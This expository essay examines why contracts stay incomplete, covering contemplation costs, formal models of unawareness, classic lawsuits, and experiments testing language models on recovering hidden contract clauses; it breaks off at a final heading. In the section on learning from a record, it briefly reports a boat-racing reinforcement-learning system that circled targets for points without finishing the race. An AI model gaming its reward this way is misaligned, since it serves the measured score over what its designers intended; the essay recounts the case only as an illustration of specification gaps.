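# Why prediction from past cases cannot list genuinely novel contingencies

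## Contracts, contingencies and the cost of thinking ahead

An incomplete contract is an agreement that has no term, or the wrong term, for some circumstance that could arise while it is in force. Almost all contracts are incomplete in this sense, and statutes, company policies and other written rules have the same defect. Economists and legal scholars have studied the causes for decades. One is that thinking ahead takes time and money, because somebody has to imagine what might happen, work out what should follow, and find the words. Software that learns from past cases, from simple statistical classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots, now does part of this work very cheaply. One sceptical argument is that the software saves time and money only in familiar situations, and leaves people about as exposed as before to events for which past cases are no guide.

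### A three-year supply agreement

Suppose a dairy agrees to buy a million plastic bottles a month from a manufacturer for three years, at ten cents a bottle. The two-page agreement fixes the quantity, price, delivery day and bottle volume, and in most months nobody looks at it.

Within three years, the manufacturer's plant may flood, or the dairy may lose its largest customer and need only half the bottles. A government may ban the plastic, or the price of oil, from which the resin in the bottles is made, may double. Each of these is a contingency, a possible future circumstance on which the right action under the contract depends. A change in the colour of the delivery vans is not a contingency, because it does not affect what the parties owe each other.

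Economists measure real agreements against an ideal called the complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines it as an enforceable agreement that specifies the reward of the person doing the work for all actions and all states of the world. If S is the set of circumstances that can arise and A is the set of things the manufacturer can do, a complete contract assigns a payment to every pair (s, a) so that the manufacturer wants to do what the dairy would want done in s. The number of pairs grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no circumstances give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Contracts are possible because one clause can cover many combinations. If resin accounts for four of the ten cents, the clause "for every 10 per cent change in the published resin price, the bottle price changes by 4 per cent" covers every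 possible resin price, but someone has to think of resin before writing it.

A contract can also look complete when it isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It specifies the goods, the date and the price. Neither party meant that the seller must deliver even after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract, read literally, requires both.

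The peas contract fails because it lacks exceptions. An elaborate term can also fail if the conditions it was written for change. *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* (Bolton, 2019) reprints part of a 1996 article by the economist Benjamin Klein about the best-known case. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher had to invest in machines and dies that were specific to General Motors, and the exclusivity protected it because General Motors might later threaten to leave. The price was Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for cars then rose sharply. On Klein's account, Fisher responded by using a great deal of labour instead of machinery and by putting its plants far from the General Motors assembly plant, since it earned 17.6 per cent on every extra dollar of wages and freight. General Motors eventually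 bought the company. The case has produced a huge literature, as Peter Klein (2009) notes in *That Great Klein (1996) Paper*, but the example does not depend on every detail of the history to show how a rise in demand can make a pricing term wrong.

### Ink costs and search costs

In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye gave an early formal explanation of why competent firms sign contracts with gaps, such as the missing resin clause in the bottle agreement. He proposed that each contingency the parties include costs them a fixed amount. Critics replied that a well-formulated contingency may cost little to include, and that there is no obvious reason for writing costs to rise in proportion to the number of contingencies. The resin clause is only one sentence long, so the dairy and the manufacturer would have included it if writing were the only obstacle.

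Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, distinguishes "ink costs", the costs of writing a contract, from "search costs", the costs of thinking through its implications, and emphasizes the latter. He takes the distinction from Benjamin Klein's chapter *The role of incomplete contracts in self-enforcing relationships* (2002). Klein had already complained in 1996 that economists focused too narrowly on ink costs, when the parties would also have to discover and negotiate a response to every potential contingency. Tirole's search costs include the strain on managers of attending to unfamiliar matters, the other work they neglect meanwhile, and the fees of lawyers and consultants.

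"Contemplation cost" is a name for the cost of thinking of contingencies and working out their consequences, as opposed to writing them down. Both tasks take a lot of effort. In a comment under Peter Klein's post, Joe Mahoney uses chess to illustrate the second. A chess player faces no uncertainty about the rules or the position, yet there are so many possible continuations that the game still produces surprises after centuries of play. Similarly, the dairy's lawyer might well think of an oil shock and still not see that a fixed price would ruin the only local supplier in the second winter.

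A foreseeable but unforeseen contingency is one that the parties could have found with more thought but did not. Tirole's example is the price of oil. He calls it "perfectly foreseeable" that this price may rise and that a contract should therefore be indexed to it, but the parties may still not think of it. Nobody at the dairy would be surprised to hear that oil prices move, but the parties did not raise it because they started from the trade's standard form, which has a fixed price.

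The parties may have good reason to leave such a gap. In Tirole's account they are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They know that something may be wrong with the standard form, but not what, and they decide how hard to look. Suppose that a lawyer charges $3,000 for a day spent looking for trouble in the bottle agreement, and that a day's search typically turns up one problem with a one-in-fifty chance of costing the two firms $100,000. The search is worth $2,000 to them, so they sensibly skip it. If it cost $100, they would buy it, and the contract would have one fewer gap. Tirole measures incompleteness by the probability that the parties will have to change the specified design afterwards. In his formal model, the cost of searching and the savings from it determine how much they search.

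Some gaps have other causes and would remain even if thinking ahead were easier. Benjamin Klein points out that the parties can deal with most future events at lower cost once they know what has happened, and that in much of the searching beforehand each side is trying to gain an informational advantage over the other. Written terms also create rigidity, since a party can insist on the letter of a clause against its purpose, as he thinks Fisher did. Bolton adds that thinking takes time and delay is often costly, so it can be sensible to let one party decide later. The dairy, for example, might reserve the power to change the shape of the bottle at sixty days' notice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a court may be unable to verify that a circumstance occurred, that a clause may cost too much to enforce, and that a manufacturer who knows its plant floods may prefer not to mention floods.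 Business relations survive these gaps partly because the parties want to keep dealing with each other, and the threat of ending the relationship largely takes the place of lawsuits.

### Learning from a record

A prediction tool is any system that produces its outputs by learning from a record of past cases and texts. Suppose an insurer holds 10,000 old supply agreements and knows which of them ended in a dispute. It describes each agreement by a few features, such as the industry, the length of the term and whether the price is indexed. A program starts with arbitrary numerical weights on these features, predicts the outcome of each old case, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, then repeats the process many times. The insurer then enters the dairy's agreement and gets a probability of dispute. A large language model learns in a similar way from a much larger record.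 It is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large body of text, and its developers then train it further to give useful answers. If the dairy's lawyer asks such a model what could go wrong with a three-year contract for plastic bottles, it will list resin prices, floods and insolvency within seconds, because people have often written about these risks in similar contracts.

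Rules and objectives that people write for AI systems can have gaps much like those in the bottle agreement. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, designers write a reward function that assigns a number to every combination of situation and action, and the software learns to collect as much reward as it can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this function as the counterpart of a contract. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and did not anticipate that the system could score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Because a reward function returns a number for every situation, its gaps are situations where that number rewards the wrong thing. The Fisher Body price formula had the same kind of gap, since it suited the conditions its drafters had in mind and worked badly in others.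 Instructions in ordinary language can also leave a case out entirely. Gaps in contracts and reward functions have similar causes, since designers cannot think of everything and may decide that more thinking is not worth the effort; *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) also names sources of value that are hard to measure. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because law and custom supply implied terms for a human contract, such as an exception for the hurricane, whereas an AI system benefits from that background only if its designers find a way to build it in.

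### The argument in four sentences

The sceptical argument concerns three kinds of case. A genuinely novel contingency is one that neither appears in the record nor is identified as relevant by the patterns learned from it. Examples are hard to give because writing one down adds it to the record. A regime change alters the relation between circumstances and outcomes. If resin makers switched from oil to plant sugar, for example, decades of data on oil prices and bottle costs would mislead the dairy. An adversarially created circumstance is one that someone brings about because the contract or rule does not cover it. For example, the manufacturer might notice that the agreement fixes the volume of the bottle but not the thickness of its walls, and start making the walls thinner.

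With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the incompleteness of contracts and rules comes from contemplation costs.
2. Prediction tools lower those costs for cases like the ones in the record.
3. They do not lower them for cases that are genuinely novel, that follow a regime change, or that an adversary creates.
4. So some incompleteness survives however cheap prediction becomes.

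Sentence (1) attributes much, though not all, of the incompleteness of contracts to contemplation costs, and economists disagree about how much these costs explain. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024), in *More Is Less*, deny that transaction costs and bounded rationality, meaning people's limited capacity to think things through, can be the whole explanation. Parties often leave out events that are easy to foresee and describe, such as a breach of the contract itself. The two economists also know of no evidence that parties rushed to write events like the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 into contracts afterward, as one might have expected. Their own explanation is that an extra clause can give the parties more to quarrel about when an event outside it occurs.

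Sentence (2) is the least controversial, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Some legal scholars expect prediction to make possible "self-driving contracts", in which software would fill in detailed terms as events unfold. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) offers some evidence that missing terms are predictable. It reports that lay readers who saw a real contract with one negotiated term masked could recover the term about half the time, twice the rate of chance. But *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates prediction from judgment, which is deciding what each possible state would be worth. Even with a tool that lists fifty contingencies, the dairy would still have to decide which ones matter and what to do about them.

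Most of the dispute concerns sentence (3). The sentence is nearly true by definition for genuinely novel contingencies, so the disagreement is about how many contingencies are novel in that strict sense, and in particular whether a model can combine familiar elements into a case that no text in its record describes. For regime changes and adversaries, the sentence is an empirical claim that could be true of some tools and false of others.

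Sentence (4) needs (3) and an unstated premise, that such cases sometimes arise and matter when they do. It does not need (1), because the cases in (3) would still surprise people even if most gaps in contracts were deliberate. It is also a weak conclusion, since it would be true whether the remainder were one contract in a million or one in five.

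## Four ways in which a contingency can be unforeseen

A contract may have no term for an event because the drafters left it out on purpose, because they forgot it, because they never combined two familiar ideas, or because they had no idea of it. A tool that learns from past cases might close one of these gaps and do nothing about another, so the sceptical argument is hard to judge without separating them.

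A drafter may foresee a contingency and deliberately leave it out of the contract. The dairy's lawyer knows that an aircraft could crash into the bottle plant, but she writes nothing about it because the chance is tiny or because a clause would cost more to negotiate than it is likely to save. A better estimate of the chance could change her mind, but she doesn't need to discover that such a crash is possible.

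An oversight is a foreseeable but unforeseen contingency, like the rise in the oil price that Tirole's parties forget. The parties have every concept they need, and the record contains similar cases. In Zhao's *Unawareness and Contracts* (2010), a man buying home insurance may put the chance of a "calamity" lower than the chance of a fire, explosion, earthquake, lightning strike, theft, storm or flood. He knows about all of these, but doesn't think of them all when he hears the general word.

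In a new combination, every element is familiar and has a name, but no recorded case joins the elements in the way that turns out to matter. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about standing water, mosquitoes and the fever, and could have written down the sentence that connected them, but they had no reason to pick it out of the enormous number of other sentences that the same words allow.

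Unawareness goes further, because the parties lack the concept of at least one element of the contingency. They could not describe it even if asked to list everything they could imagine. Karni and Vierø mention Columbus, who could allow for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but not for discovering a new continent.

The difference between an oversight and a new combination is a matter of degree, since a patient drafter may hit on a pairing that nobody has recorded. New combinations are more sharply distinct from unawareness. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) illustrates this with a table of three objects and three attributes, with five cells crossed and four blank. A later discovery puts a cross in one of the blanks and adds two new objects and a fourth attribute. Someone with only the old table could have gone through the four blanks one by one and reached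 the right one, but could not have found the fourth attribute that way. Sinclair-Desgagné proposes roughly this search as a method, though he grants that its practical value "remains to be seen", and somebody would still have to find out which blanks deserve a cross.

### Risk, uncertainty and "unknown unknowns"

The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people can calculate the odds or take them from a long run of similar cases, as an insurer does with floods. Under uncertainty they have no such basis for the odds, as when the dairy wonders whether the government will ban its plastic. In both, somebody has already thought of the event. A deliberate omission can therefore involve either risk or uncertainty. An oversight or a new combination becomes one or the other only when somebody points it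 out, because until then the parties have no event in mind to be uncertain about.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US secretary of defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, and writers have since used it for several different things. Zhao reserves it for something a person does not know, does not know that he does not know, and so on without end, whereas someone who is merely uncertain knows that he does not know. By this definition, an oversight is an unknown unknown until the person notices it. Sinclair-Desgagné uses the phrase for contingencies that lack a description beforehand, yet he includes a blank in a table that later acquires a cross, which anyone with the old table could have described. The claim that software cannot find unknown unknowns is therefore too vague to assess. It is false of many oversights, since a language model will list resin prices and floods on request,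 but it may be true of missing concepts.

### Why a missing concept has no probability

Ordinary probability starts from a state space, which is a list of all the ways things could turn out. Each state has a probability, the probabilities add up to 1, and an event is a set of states. Suppose the dairy sees three ways its first year could go, exactly one of which will happen. Deliveries run smoothly with probability 0.6, the resin price doubles with probability 0.3, and the plant floods with probability 0.1. If the dairy then learns that there will be no flood, it applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. It removes the flood and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion, to about 0.67 and 0.33.

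Evidence of this kind can only shrink the list. A state that starts with probability zero stays at zero, and a possibility missing from the list has no probability at all, because nobody has identified it to assign one. The dairy could add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability of 0.05, but it could not write a specific term for that event because it would not know what it wanted done. Eric Maskin and Tirole proved that under certain conditions parties can manage without describing events as long as they foresee their possible gains and losses, but the dairy cannot foresee those for "something else" either.

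### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

One might hope to represent an unaware person with a cleverer model built from the same ingredients. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this is impossible under some natural conditions. Their example is a man who contracts to have a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants it. (The economist Oliver Hart had admitted to missing exactly this when he planned his own home.) They lay down three conditions on what it is to be unaware:

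- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that he does not know it.
- Nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a particular event.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that people know whatever is true in every state, an assumption logicians call necessitation. The proof from these four assumptions is short.

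1. Suppose the man is unaware of the driveway regulations. By the third condition, he is also unaware of the fact that he is unaware of them. Call this fact F.
2. Apply the first condition to F. He does not know that he does not know F.
3. By the second condition, there is no state in which he knows F. So "he does not know F" is true in every state.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together mean that he fails to know something that is true in every state.
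5. Necessitation rules this out. So he cannot have been unaware of the regulations, and the same reasoning works for any other event.

In symbols, let Ω be the set of all states, ∅ the empty set, K(E) the set of states in which the man knows E, and U(E) the set of states in which he is unaware of E, and let ¬ mean "not". Then U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Giving up necessitation does not help much. If the model keeps only the assumption that someone who knows one event also knows whatever it implies, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. A second theorem uses a much weaker assumption, that anyone who is aware of a possibility can recognize a trivial truth about it, such as "if the city forbids the driveway, then the city forbids the driveway". Under that assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

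Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. In one house, the dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at strange dogs. One night both are silent, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers a man, a dog and nobody all possible. He seems to be unaware of the human intruder in the sense that interests economists, because he does not know that there was one and does not know that he does not know. This is true only in the state where both animals are silent, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same set of states. Watson is aware of the possibility that nobody came, so the model absurdly implies that he is also aware of precisely what he is unaware of.

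Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to how these models use a state. It is both the economist's complete description of how the world might be and the description in the mind of the person being modeled. But someone who has never thought of driveway regulations should have a less complete description than the economist's.

"Unaware" has a broader meaning in the theorem than in the fourfold distinction. It covers the man with the driveway, who knew what city regulations were, as well as another of their examples, a doctor fifty years earlier who did not foresee the possibility of AIDS. The formal result therefore also applies to an oversight until the person notices it. A checklist would have been enough to prevent the driveway oversight, but the doctor had to wait for somebody to discover the disease.

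### Repairs and objections

The theorem shows a limit of one kind of model, and several economists and philosophers have built or defended alternatives. Dekel and colleagues sketched one in which the states in a person's mind can leave a statement neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) constructed a more general state-space model that allows several people to be unaware of different things. Zhao explains that in such models an unaware person is missing a whole question, not just some of the answers. Suppose a job can have high or low pay and good or bad working conditions, which makes four states. A worker who has never thought about working conditions sees only two states, high pay and low pay. By contrast, a worker who is certain that conditions will be good has considered the question and answered it.

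*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) rejects the conclusion more directly, maintaining that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one of them, but finds no reason to think they are inadequate for the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects to the necessitation assumption. Rathke argues that a person who is unaware of something violates that assumption anyway, so nobody can use it to refute the standard model, and that a revised version leaves room for unawareness. This objection is fair against the first theorem but weaker against the second, which does not assume full necessitation. In any case, a better model of an unaware party does not enable that party to name what it is missing.

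A person can still know that he is missing something. The theorem's second condition only rules out his knowing which event it is, and Dekel and colleagues accept that he "may well know that he is unaware of some event". Tirole's parties are in this position, since they suspect that something is wrong with the standard form but don't know what. Karni and Vierø describe a model by the economist Kochov in which someone who knows that his picture of the world may be incomplete uses a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In contracts, the familiar response is a force majeure clause, which excuses performance after extraordinary events without listing them all. Knowing that it is missing something can help the dairy decide how much flexibility to buy, but not what to put in a specific clause.

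Karni and Vierø ask what a reasonable person should do when a new possibility turns up. Suppose the dairy, with its three states, reads that the plastic releases a compound that acts like a hormone, an idea neither firm had ever encountered, and that shops may refuse the bottles. It adds a fourth state and gives it a probability of 0.2. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the other three probabilities shrink in proportion, so the dairy multiplies each by 0.8.

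| First year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries run smoothly | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Resin price doubles | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Plant floods | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Shops refuse the bottles | not on the list | 0.20 |

Smooth deliveries are still twice as probable as a doubling of the price, which is still three times as probable as a flood. If a laboratory later shows the report to be false, Bayes' rule removes the new state and restores the original probabilities, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism". They derive it from conditions on choice, mainly that a discovery does not change how a person ranks two options that differ only in the old states. The rule also covers the bowls of water in Panama, where the doctors discovered no new object and only had to raise the probability of a known connection from zero.

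The theory does not produce the figure of 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where the starting probabilities come from either. That is true, but it helps a contract drafter little, because the rule applies only after the discovery and the drafter needed the new possibility before signing. Some discoveries may also change the old odds. If the report on the plastic also revealed that resin makers were closing half their factories, the dairy should think a doubling of the price more probable relative to a flood. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

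### Three lawsuits

Real disputes illustrate these categories and show how much depends on whose knowledge is considered. In the Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay", meaning from a ship called Peerless. The seller offered cotton from a Peerless that had sailed from Bombay in December. The buyers refused it and pleaded that they had meant another Peerless, which had sailed in October. The seller's lawyer argued that the contract named the ship only so that the agreement would end if the vessel was lost. On that reading, the phrase that caused the dispute was itself a provision for a contingency. The judges found for the buyers on the pleadings, which means that they assumed the buyers' account was true and decided only whether it was a good defence, and no jury ever decided what the two sides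 had in mind.

Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* gives the usual version, in which neither side knew of the second ship, and points out that a departure date or the ship's identifying number would have prevented the dispute. If that version is right, the second Peerless was new to the parties, but the shipping trade almost certainly knew that ships share names. ShipIndex's *Peerless ship citations in the ship database* has many entries, including one for a Peerless of 1858 from Aberystwyth with the official number 21670 and one for a Peerless that reached Australia in September 1863. During the argument, the presiding judge compared the case to a sale of wine from a named estate when two estates have that name. Anyone who asks whether a name refers to only one thing can easily see the problem, so this was an oversight.

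The Court of Queen's Bench decided Taylor v Caldwell in 1863. Taylor had hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four days of concerts in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day. The hall burned down before the first concert through nobody's fault, and the agreement had no term about fire. The judges excused both sides, reasoning that both had taken the hall's continued existence for granted. People in the trade knew about fires, since the theatre at Covent Garden had burned down in 1808 and again in 1856.

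The judges supposed that the parties had not had a fire in mind, which would make this an oversight as well. But the contract would read the same if both men had thought of fire and considered it too improbable to discuss. Readers can seldom tell from the text of an agreement whether a gap is deliberate. The legal answer was the newer element in Taylor v Caldwell, because earlier English courts had generally held people to promises that contained no exceptions. Later parties could rely on the implied exception as a market default, a term that the law supplies when the contract does not.

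Oglebay Norton v Armco, which the Supreme Court of Ohio decided in 1990, is harder to classify. From 1957 Oglebay Norton had carried iron ore across the Great Lakes for Armco, a steelmaker. Armco paid the rate that the leading ore shippers recognized for the season, which a trade journal published. The drafters had provided for a season without a recognized rate, in which case the companies would agree on a price, taking into account what the leading independent vessel operators were charging. The steel industry declined in the 1980s, the published rate disappeared, and the companies could not agree on a replacement. The trial court set a rate of $6.25 a ton for the 1986 season, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision.

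The drafters had therefore foreseen that the index might disappear. They missed the possibility that the index and its substitute would fail together, which could happen because both depended on the same industry's customs. Everyone involved could have described this possibility in 1957. The combination was probably new to the ore trade, which had worked with a published rate for decades, but it was less new to the world at large, since price lists in other trades had stopped appearing before.

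None of these disputes arose from a missing concept. Three well-known cases cannot establish how rare missing concepts are, but they show that expensive gaps can arise even when no concept is missing.

### Novel relative to a record and a vocabulary

A contingency can thus be new to two merchants and routine for their trade. A concept can likewise be unknown to one person and familiar to another. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer whose crop comes out deformed after several normal seasons. The farmer knows about seed, fertiliser and weather, but has no concept of a fungus and does not know that fungicide exists. More harvests alone are unlikely to supply either idea, but a neighbour can explain both in a sentence. Innes and colleagues built a software agent that starts with similar gaps and learns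 from its own trials and from an expert's messages, which may contain entirely new concepts. In simulations it arrived at the best decisions. They assume, however, that the expert understands the whole problem and gives sincere and relevant advice. The method therefore cannot supply a concept that nobody has.

A prediction tool can do what the neighbour did if its record contains the concept. A language model trained on agricultural textbooks will list fungus for a farmer who has never heard of it, because its record already covers that contingency. Conversely, the bottle manufacturer may know that its only skilled mould-maker plans to retire next spring, which no published text will contain.

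Whether a contingency is novel therefore depends on the record, the vocabulary and the date, because the record and vocabulary both grow. Here, a contingency is "genuinely novel" if, when the parties use the prediction tool, it is new both to the tool's record and to the patterns learned from that record. An oversight by the parties is not genuinely novel if the record contains similar cases, and neither is a contingency involving a concept that only the parties lack. A new combination qualifies only if the tool would omit it despite being able to express it. A contingency involving a concept missing from the whole record qualifies unless the tool can form the concept from what it has learned and identify it as relevant.

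## What prediction tools add for familiar contingencies

An oversight is the easiest gap for a prediction tool to close, because the record already contains similar cases and the parties only need a reminder. Some legal scholars expect these tools to do much more than remind. Two proposals that predate chatbots describe how software could make contracts far more complete, and experiments from 2026 partly test how well software handles familiar cases.

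### Contracts that set their own terms

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, proposed that parties agree on a broad objective instead of writing detailed terms in advance. When the time came to perform, software would use information gathered after signing to turn that objective into specific instructions. In the extreme case, the parties would agree only on the outcome they want and how to divide the gains from it.

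The dairy and the bottle manufacturer might agree, for example, to keep the dairy supplied at the lowest joint cost and to split any savings equally. Each week the software would read resin prices, the dairy's orders and the stock at both plants. It would predict the cost of each possible production plan, then set how many bottles the manufacturer makes and what the dairy pays. If the price of resin doubled, the price of a bottle would change even though the contract had no clause about resin.

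Such a contract needs three technologies. Prediction identifies the best action in a given situation, monitoring detects whether that situation has arisen, and communication sends the instruction to the parties. A party that ignores an instruction breaches the contract, and the other party can sue. This distinguishes self-driving contracts from "smart contracts", which enforce some of their terms automatically.

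Car insurance was the main working example in 2017. A device in the car records how fast, how far and when a customer drives and how she brakes, and the insurer's software adjusts her premium. Casey and Niblett called these programmes primitive because they changed only future prices and let customers opt out. They also said that fully self-driving contracts did not yet exist. *Self-Driving Contracts and AI* (2024), however, describes contracts that rely on predictive algorithms instead of a human referee as "in fact already with us".

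Casey and Niblett call self-driving contracts complete because they "specify actions for every contingency". The contracts are complete in the same sense as a reward function, because a program can return an instruction for any set of inputs. But the software only replaces missing terms with instructions that may be wrong, and a wrong term is also a gap, as the boat race showed.

The instructions will probably be good when resin becomes expensive, because the software has data on many earlier price changes. But suppose shops refuse the dairy's bottles after a report that the plastic releases a hormone-like compound. Software with no input for such reports would register only a fall in orders. It might recommend that the manufacturer cut its price when the dairy needs a different plastic. Waiting until after the event can substitute for foresight only if the software receives the relevant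 facts.

### Learning from how earlier contracts turned out

Williams's *Predictive Contracting* (2019) still has drafters write the terms before anyone signs. A machine-learning system would analyse past contracts and their outcomes, such as lawsuits, late deliveries and administrative costs, and estimate which terms go with which outcomes. With data on thousands of procurement contracts, for example, it might estimate that one version of a delivery clause is 10 per cent more likely than another to result in late performance by a certain type of supplier.

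Drafters have seldom been able to learn this way. Companies often manage their contracts haphazardly, rarely record how they turned out, and have lacked the tools to analyse them. Williams cites a study by the legal scholars Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott of a clause in cross-border government bonds. A court gave the clause an unexpected and unwelcome meaning, yet 90 per cent of the contracts went on using it, and its use increased even as drafters understood it less.

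Such a system could catch some oversights even if nobody asked about them. If supply agreements that lacked a resin clause ended in disputes whenever oil prices rose, the system would detect the pattern in the data and warn the dairy's lawyer about a risk she had forgotten. This is an advantage over a checklist, which contains only what somebody thought to include.

Because the system learns from past outcomes, it helps only with clauses and events that recur. To compare two delivery clauses, it needs many contracts with each clause and enough late deliveries to show a difference in results. Williams therefore expects it to begin with simple, high-volume documents such as sales and nondisclosure agreements, and to reach financing and acquisition agreements later. The system cannot learn from past outcomes how well a clause handles an event that has never happened.

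### Hiding a clause and asking for it back

To test whether software can supply a missing contract term, a researcher needs to know the correct term already. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman therefore hid clauses in real contracts. A reader saw the rest of the contract and a short account of a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled, then chose among four answers. The method copies one way of training language models, in which a program learns by predicting hidden words.

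Arbel and Hoffman took their first three contracts from PACER, the US federal courts' paid database, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. One is a contract for plastic bottles, in which Milo's Tea Company agreed to buy all it needed of certain containers from CKS Packaging. In the invented dispute, the tea company writes that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. The manufacturer makes the bottles and stores them for months, but the tea company then refuses to take them. The hidden clause allows the manufacturer to invoice for stock it holds because of a purchase order or a forecast, so the tea company has to pay.

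The other two disputes were about a talent agency's commission after an injured rapper cancelled a show, and a law firm's fee after its client settled a claim without consulting the firm.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The study also included six language models, each run twenty times without internet access or other tools. The lay readers chose the right answer 55 per cent of the time, the students did slightly better, and the lawyers and judges reached about 59 per cent. The models averaged 88.3 per cent, ranging from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6.

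These averages hide large differences between the contracts. Lay readers were right about the rapper 32.2 per cent of the time and about the law firm 71.1 per cent. Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the bottles. Most of those who got it wrong thought that the tea company owed money only on signed purchase orders, a sensible commercial arrangement that these companies had not made. The models did no better than lay readers on the bottles. Because there were only three contracts, Arbel and Hoffman treat the pooled figures as a description of only these disputes. The differences between the human groups were not statistically significant.

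A follow-up question tested in more detail whether readers had understood the hidden term. Human readers answered both questions correctly about 26 per cent of the time and the models 54 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for chance. Of the 84 runs that had correctly held the tea company liable, none chose the right price for the extra bottles. The hidden term let the manufacturer charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage, but 81 of the runs chose the contract price, which appeared conspicuously near the start of the agreement. A drafter who relied on these answers would have known who should pay but written the wrong amount into the contract.

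### Usual terms and unusual ones

The models could have reached the right answers using either the market default for that type of contract or clues in the particular agreement. Arbel and Hoffman separated the two by changing the models' input. In one check they gave the models only the title of the contract and the dispute. In another they rewrote each contract to favour the opposite side but left the questions and answer options unchanged.

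They also tried the method on 119 commercial contracts from the US securities regulator's public database, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026. For these contracts, they had a model classify each hidden clause as following or reversing the usual default.

| What the models had to recover | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Hidden clause in the three original contracts | 88% |
| The same clauses from the title and dispute alone | 68% |
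| Hidden clause in the reversed contracts | 60% |
| Hidden clause in 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Those of the 119 that followed the default | 93.6% |
| Those of the 119 that reversed the default | 59.8% |

Removing the text did not significantly change accuracy for the law firm's contract or the bottles, because the usual arrangement was enough to find the answer. For the rapper's contract, accuracy fell almost to chance. When the contracts were reversed, the models changed many of their predictions, but not enough. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" and estimate that about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the language of the contract.

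Memory does not easily explain the result for the 119 contracts, because companies filed 112 of them after training ended for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two models scored 91.1 and 88.4 per cent on those 112. Accuracy was highest on standard documents, at 98 per cent for promissory notes and 95 per cent for credit facilities. It fell to 76 per cent for employment agreements and 61 per cent for indemnification clauses, under which one party covers the other's losses.

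The gap between 93.6 and 59.8 per cent matters most for the sceptical argument. Arbel and Hoffman call it "suggestive evidence", because a model sorted the clauses and experts might disagree with its choices. The 59.8 per cent also counts in the models' favour, because a model that only repeated standard terms would score close to zero on clauses that reverse them. The models were therefore using the rest of the text. But the high overall score depends on the share of unusual clauses in the sample. The figures imply that only about 18 per cent of the clauses reversed a default. If half had, the same models would have got about 77 per cent right.

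All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of them they all chose the same wrong answer. In a further model-assisted check, each of the five hidden clauses turned out to reverse a convention. One, for instance, let a licence holder pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent.

If the models' errors were independent, an error rate of 13 per cent would mean that the chance of all six getting a given contract wrong was about 0.13⁶, or five in a million. Some contracts are harder than others for any reader, which explains part of the overlap in errors, but a drafter who gets the same answer from six models still has much less than six independent opinions. Arbel and Hoffman accept this, and say that a panel of models makes an answer easier to contest and replicate but does not verify it independently.

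They also checked whether the models did well only on multiple-choice tests. For 145 newly filed agreements, they asked a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute. The models could often guess the winner from the description of the dispute alone. On disputes that the other models had mostly got wrong without the contract, showing a model the contract raised its accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which is still no better than tossing a coin. When the models had to write the missing provision themselves, another model graded 53 per cent of their attempts as correct without the contract and 61 per cent with it.

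### Somebody had thought of every hidden clause

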